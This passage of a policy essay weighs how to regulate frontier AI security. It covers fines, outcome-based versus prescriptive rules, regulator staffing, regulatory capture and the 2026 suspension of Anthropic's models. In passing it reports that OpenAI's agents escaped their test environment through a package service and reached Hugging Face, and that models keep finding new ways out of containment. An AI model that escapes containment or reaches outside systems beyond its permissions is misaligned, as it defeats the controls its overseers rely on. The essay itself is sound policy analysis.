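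Large enough fines can also change a company's decision. In the invented example of weight theft, the developer would be about $105m worse off if it bought the level of security that was best for everyone. A single $1m fine, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would be too small to persuade it to do so. The FRONTIER Act allows $1m for each day a violation continues, which would reach $105m after 105 days. RAND's example of a penalty for a critical failure, $10m plus $5m a day, would reach that amount after 19 days. These figures assume that the regulator would certainly discover the violation. If the chance of discovery were only 50%, the fine would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

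### Setting an outcome or prescribing a measure

A common complaint about regulation is that companies learn to satisfy a checklist and stop thinking about security. OpenAI, for example, would have complied with a rule against connecting test environments directly to the internet, yet its agents got out through the package service. If the rule had required OpenAI to keep models from reaching outside systems, the company would have broken it in May, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

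Mitch and colleagues give a simpler example. A rule that requires a fence around dangerous chemicals makes sense for a factory but not for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on the right doors would protect the chemicals better. The American rules for chemical sites therefore set 18 security goals and let each site decide how to meet them. Outcome-based rules like these also let a company adopt a better method as soon as one appears.

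Prescriptive rules have advantages too. A security manager who spoke to the RAND researchers found such rules easier to understand and follow because they left less room for argument. They are also much easier to check. An inspector can find out in a day whether a company encrypts its weights, but testing whether a crime syndicate could steal them takes a skilled team and perhaps months of work.

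Even realistic trial attacks may leave a regulator unsure how secure a developer is. If each attack had a 20% chance of success, ten in a row would all fail only about 11% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that the true chance was lower. But if each had a 2% chance, ten would all fail about 82% of the time. A handful of trial attacks can therefore expose bad security, but cannot show that the risk is below 2%. The regulator also has to examine how the defences work, which is easier if a few measures are mandatory.

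For this reason, many security regimes, including RAND's mandatory scheme, combine prescriptive and outcome-based rules. RAND's scheme prescribes basic protections for every covered developer and sets outcomes for the hardest problem, stopping state attackers. For AI, it would be sensible to prescribe measures that work almost everywhere, such as multifactor authentication and records of who has used the weights. An outcome-based rule suits containment better, because test environments vary and models keep finding new ways to escape them.

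### Rules that take too long

The same division partly answers the objection that AI changes too fast for regulation. A legislature can set a goal that stays valid for years, while a regulator updates the list of basic measures. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year. Verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep up with new technology, and would lose their licences if the methods became obsolete.

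The first rules would still take time. If the FRONTIER Act had become law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have had until the end of June to issue the minimum requirements, and existing developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI changed its monitoring within 11 days of recognising that Astra might be dangerous. Regulation cannot match that speed, so companies will always need to go beyond the written rules. But a legal minimum would prevent a company from weakening its defences just as quickly.

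The FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with computing power above a set threshold. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold to exempt smaller models that proved harmless, but could not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a future model below the threshold could be dangerous, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The American AI Security Act addresses delay by giving the NSA a deadline for its review. If the NSA misses the deadline, the company may release the model. This protects developers and their customers because officials could not block a product just by doing nothing. But if the NSA had too few reviewers for a sudden rush of new models, some could reach the public without a completed review.

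### Expertise that governments lack

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) says that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Universities and governments cannot match the pay. An official who has never worked on a frontier model may struggle to tell a serious weakness from a harmless one, or believe a company's explanation because nobody else can offer a different one.

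Understaffing can make good rules fail. Mitch and colleagues found that the US programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies began using services it had not approved. Something similar could happen in AI if a regulator took on more reviews than its staff could handle.

However, only a few companies develop frontier AI. A regulator of health data has to watch more than a million organisations, while an AI regulator could assign a permanent team to each major company. The regulator would need people who could attack the company's defences and judge the results, but they would not need to know as much as its engineers about how to build a model. Governments already employ some people with these skills. NSA specialists carry out trial attacks for defence contractors, and RAND suggests that they could do the same for AI developers.

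The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private verifiers instead. Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the most serious threats, because a verifier without access to intelligence cannot judge whether a company could withstand a particular state's methods. Verifiers could still check most containment failures, which leave evidence in the company's records. A regulator could use both kinds of review and keep its few specialists for assessing defences against states.

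Hatheway would prefer a network of independent research institutes with their own computing power and stable public or charitable funding. These institutes could train people who did not expect to work for the companies later, though building them would take years. Hatheway also argues that a review without consequences is not oversight, which is a fair criticism of the June executive order.

### Rules that large companies help to write

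Expertise also gives companies influence over the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, sometimes because they supply its information and advisers or later hire its staff. Hatheway notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" and works through voluntary agreements. The center can do careful work, but it depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

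Large developers have supported some regulation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work. Critics could say that OpenAI wants rules it can easily afford, as they said of Amodei. It is better to judge a rule by whether it would make its supporters do something they would otherwise avoid.

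Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit states' powers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors want to spare companies a patchwork of conflicting rules. But if a regulator too friendly to the industry later weakened the federal rules, states could not fill the gap. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was "a strong federal law", so the value of trading state authority for a federal law depends on how strong that law is.

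The bill has some protections against capture. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and a congressional watchdog would report on them every year. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could sue developers for penalties, so a company would have to win over more than one set of officials. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California probably could have sued OpenAI even under this bill.

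Another clause weakens those protections. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade small organisations to take on a risky job, but it would also prevent a hospital from suing a verifier whose carelessness had cost it millions. The verifier's main reason to be careful would then be the threat of losing its licence, which depends on the same regulator that the industry might capture.

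### Small firms and foreign competitors

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors use spending thresholds to address the worry about small firms. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. A company that has spent $1bn on AI can afford an annual audit.

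Under these thresholds, however, a developer that had spent $9bn would not need a verifier, even if its model was as dangerous as a larger competitor's. A thief would have good reason to target that developer instead. The government could reduce the problem by basing a company's duties on what its models can do, though measuring abilities is harder than reading a company's accounts. It could also help smaller companies pay for protection without changing the standard.

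Security rules that apply to every company selling in a market can reduce the disadvantage to domestic companies. The EU's security duty applies to anyone who offers a sufficiently capable model in Europe, so American and Chinese developers face the same requirement there. But a foreign developer can avoid the rules by staying out of the market, and a regulator would find it hard to inspect a data centre in another country. The rules therefore cannot remove the advantage of a state-backed rival that does not need customers in that market.

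Some companies may still lose part of their lead because of regulation. Supporters of strict rules should accept this and explain why the added safety is worth it. Their case is strong when a rule mainly prevents theft, since a company could lose its entire lead if its model were stolen, and weaker when a rule mainly adds paperwork.

### Washington's disputes with Anthropic

Governments can also use security powers for purposes largely unrelated to public safety. Two events in 2026 support this objection. In February, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon. In June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

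The government may have had good reasons for the June suspension, since Anthropic had warned about what Mythos could do. But because officials did not define their concerns, outsiders could not tell whether a narrower order would have been enough. The export controls targeted foreign nationals, but the shutdown that followed also cut off customers who were using the models to repair software.

The February dispute makes the June decision harder to trust. The government was a large potential customer that had its own reasons to want fewer limits on what the models could do. Four months later, it was also judging whether the same company's models were too dangerous to use. The timing does not show that the dispute led to the decision. But without published criteria and reasons, the government could not easily have proved that its motives were sound, nor could Anthropic have proved that they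 weren't.

No AI licensing law existed in June, and the executive order issued that month had ruled out mandatory clearance under its own framework. Officials used other powers. People often cite these events as a reason to oppose new government powers over AI, but refusing to pass an AI law would not have protected Anthropic. A good law could have protected it by stating when the government may suspend a model, what it must prove and who can overrule it.

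The FRONTIER Act includes such a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order immediately suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the suspension, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The company could request a hearing within ten days, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed.

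A suspension like the one in June might still not get proper review. Courts could not examine a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issued a final one. A three-week suspension could therefore end before any judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the original reasons. Anthropic's draft would put a judge in charge from the start. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but they would have to weigh difficult technical evidence in very little time.

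The FRONTIER Act would also bar the rest of the government, including the President, from restricting a model in any other way because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar ban on other agencies. The FRONTIER Act's ban depends on the government's stated or actual reason, so officials who cited a broader concern, such as keeping advanced technology from foreign rivals, might argue that it did not apply. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring the same reasons, time limits and hearings whenever the government shuts down a model on security grounds.

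Who holds the power also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model even if the Under Secretary for AI Security disagreed, so one political appointee would have the final say. Under RAND's mandatory scheme, a five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major enforcement decisions. A board would be slower, but a president would find it harder to use against a disfavoured company. The American AI Security Act raises a different concern because the NSA hacks foreign computers. If a model found a flaw useful for hacking in common software, the NSA might want to keep it secret, even though the public would usually be safer if the software's maker fixed it.

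Officials can also fail the public by leaving a favoured company alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophe to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could decide not to act. State attorneys general could sue over broken rules, but they could not issue an emergency order. A hospital that learned of the danger could not demand one either. A right to ask a judge to review the Secretary's refusal would give people at risk some protection against a government too close to the company.
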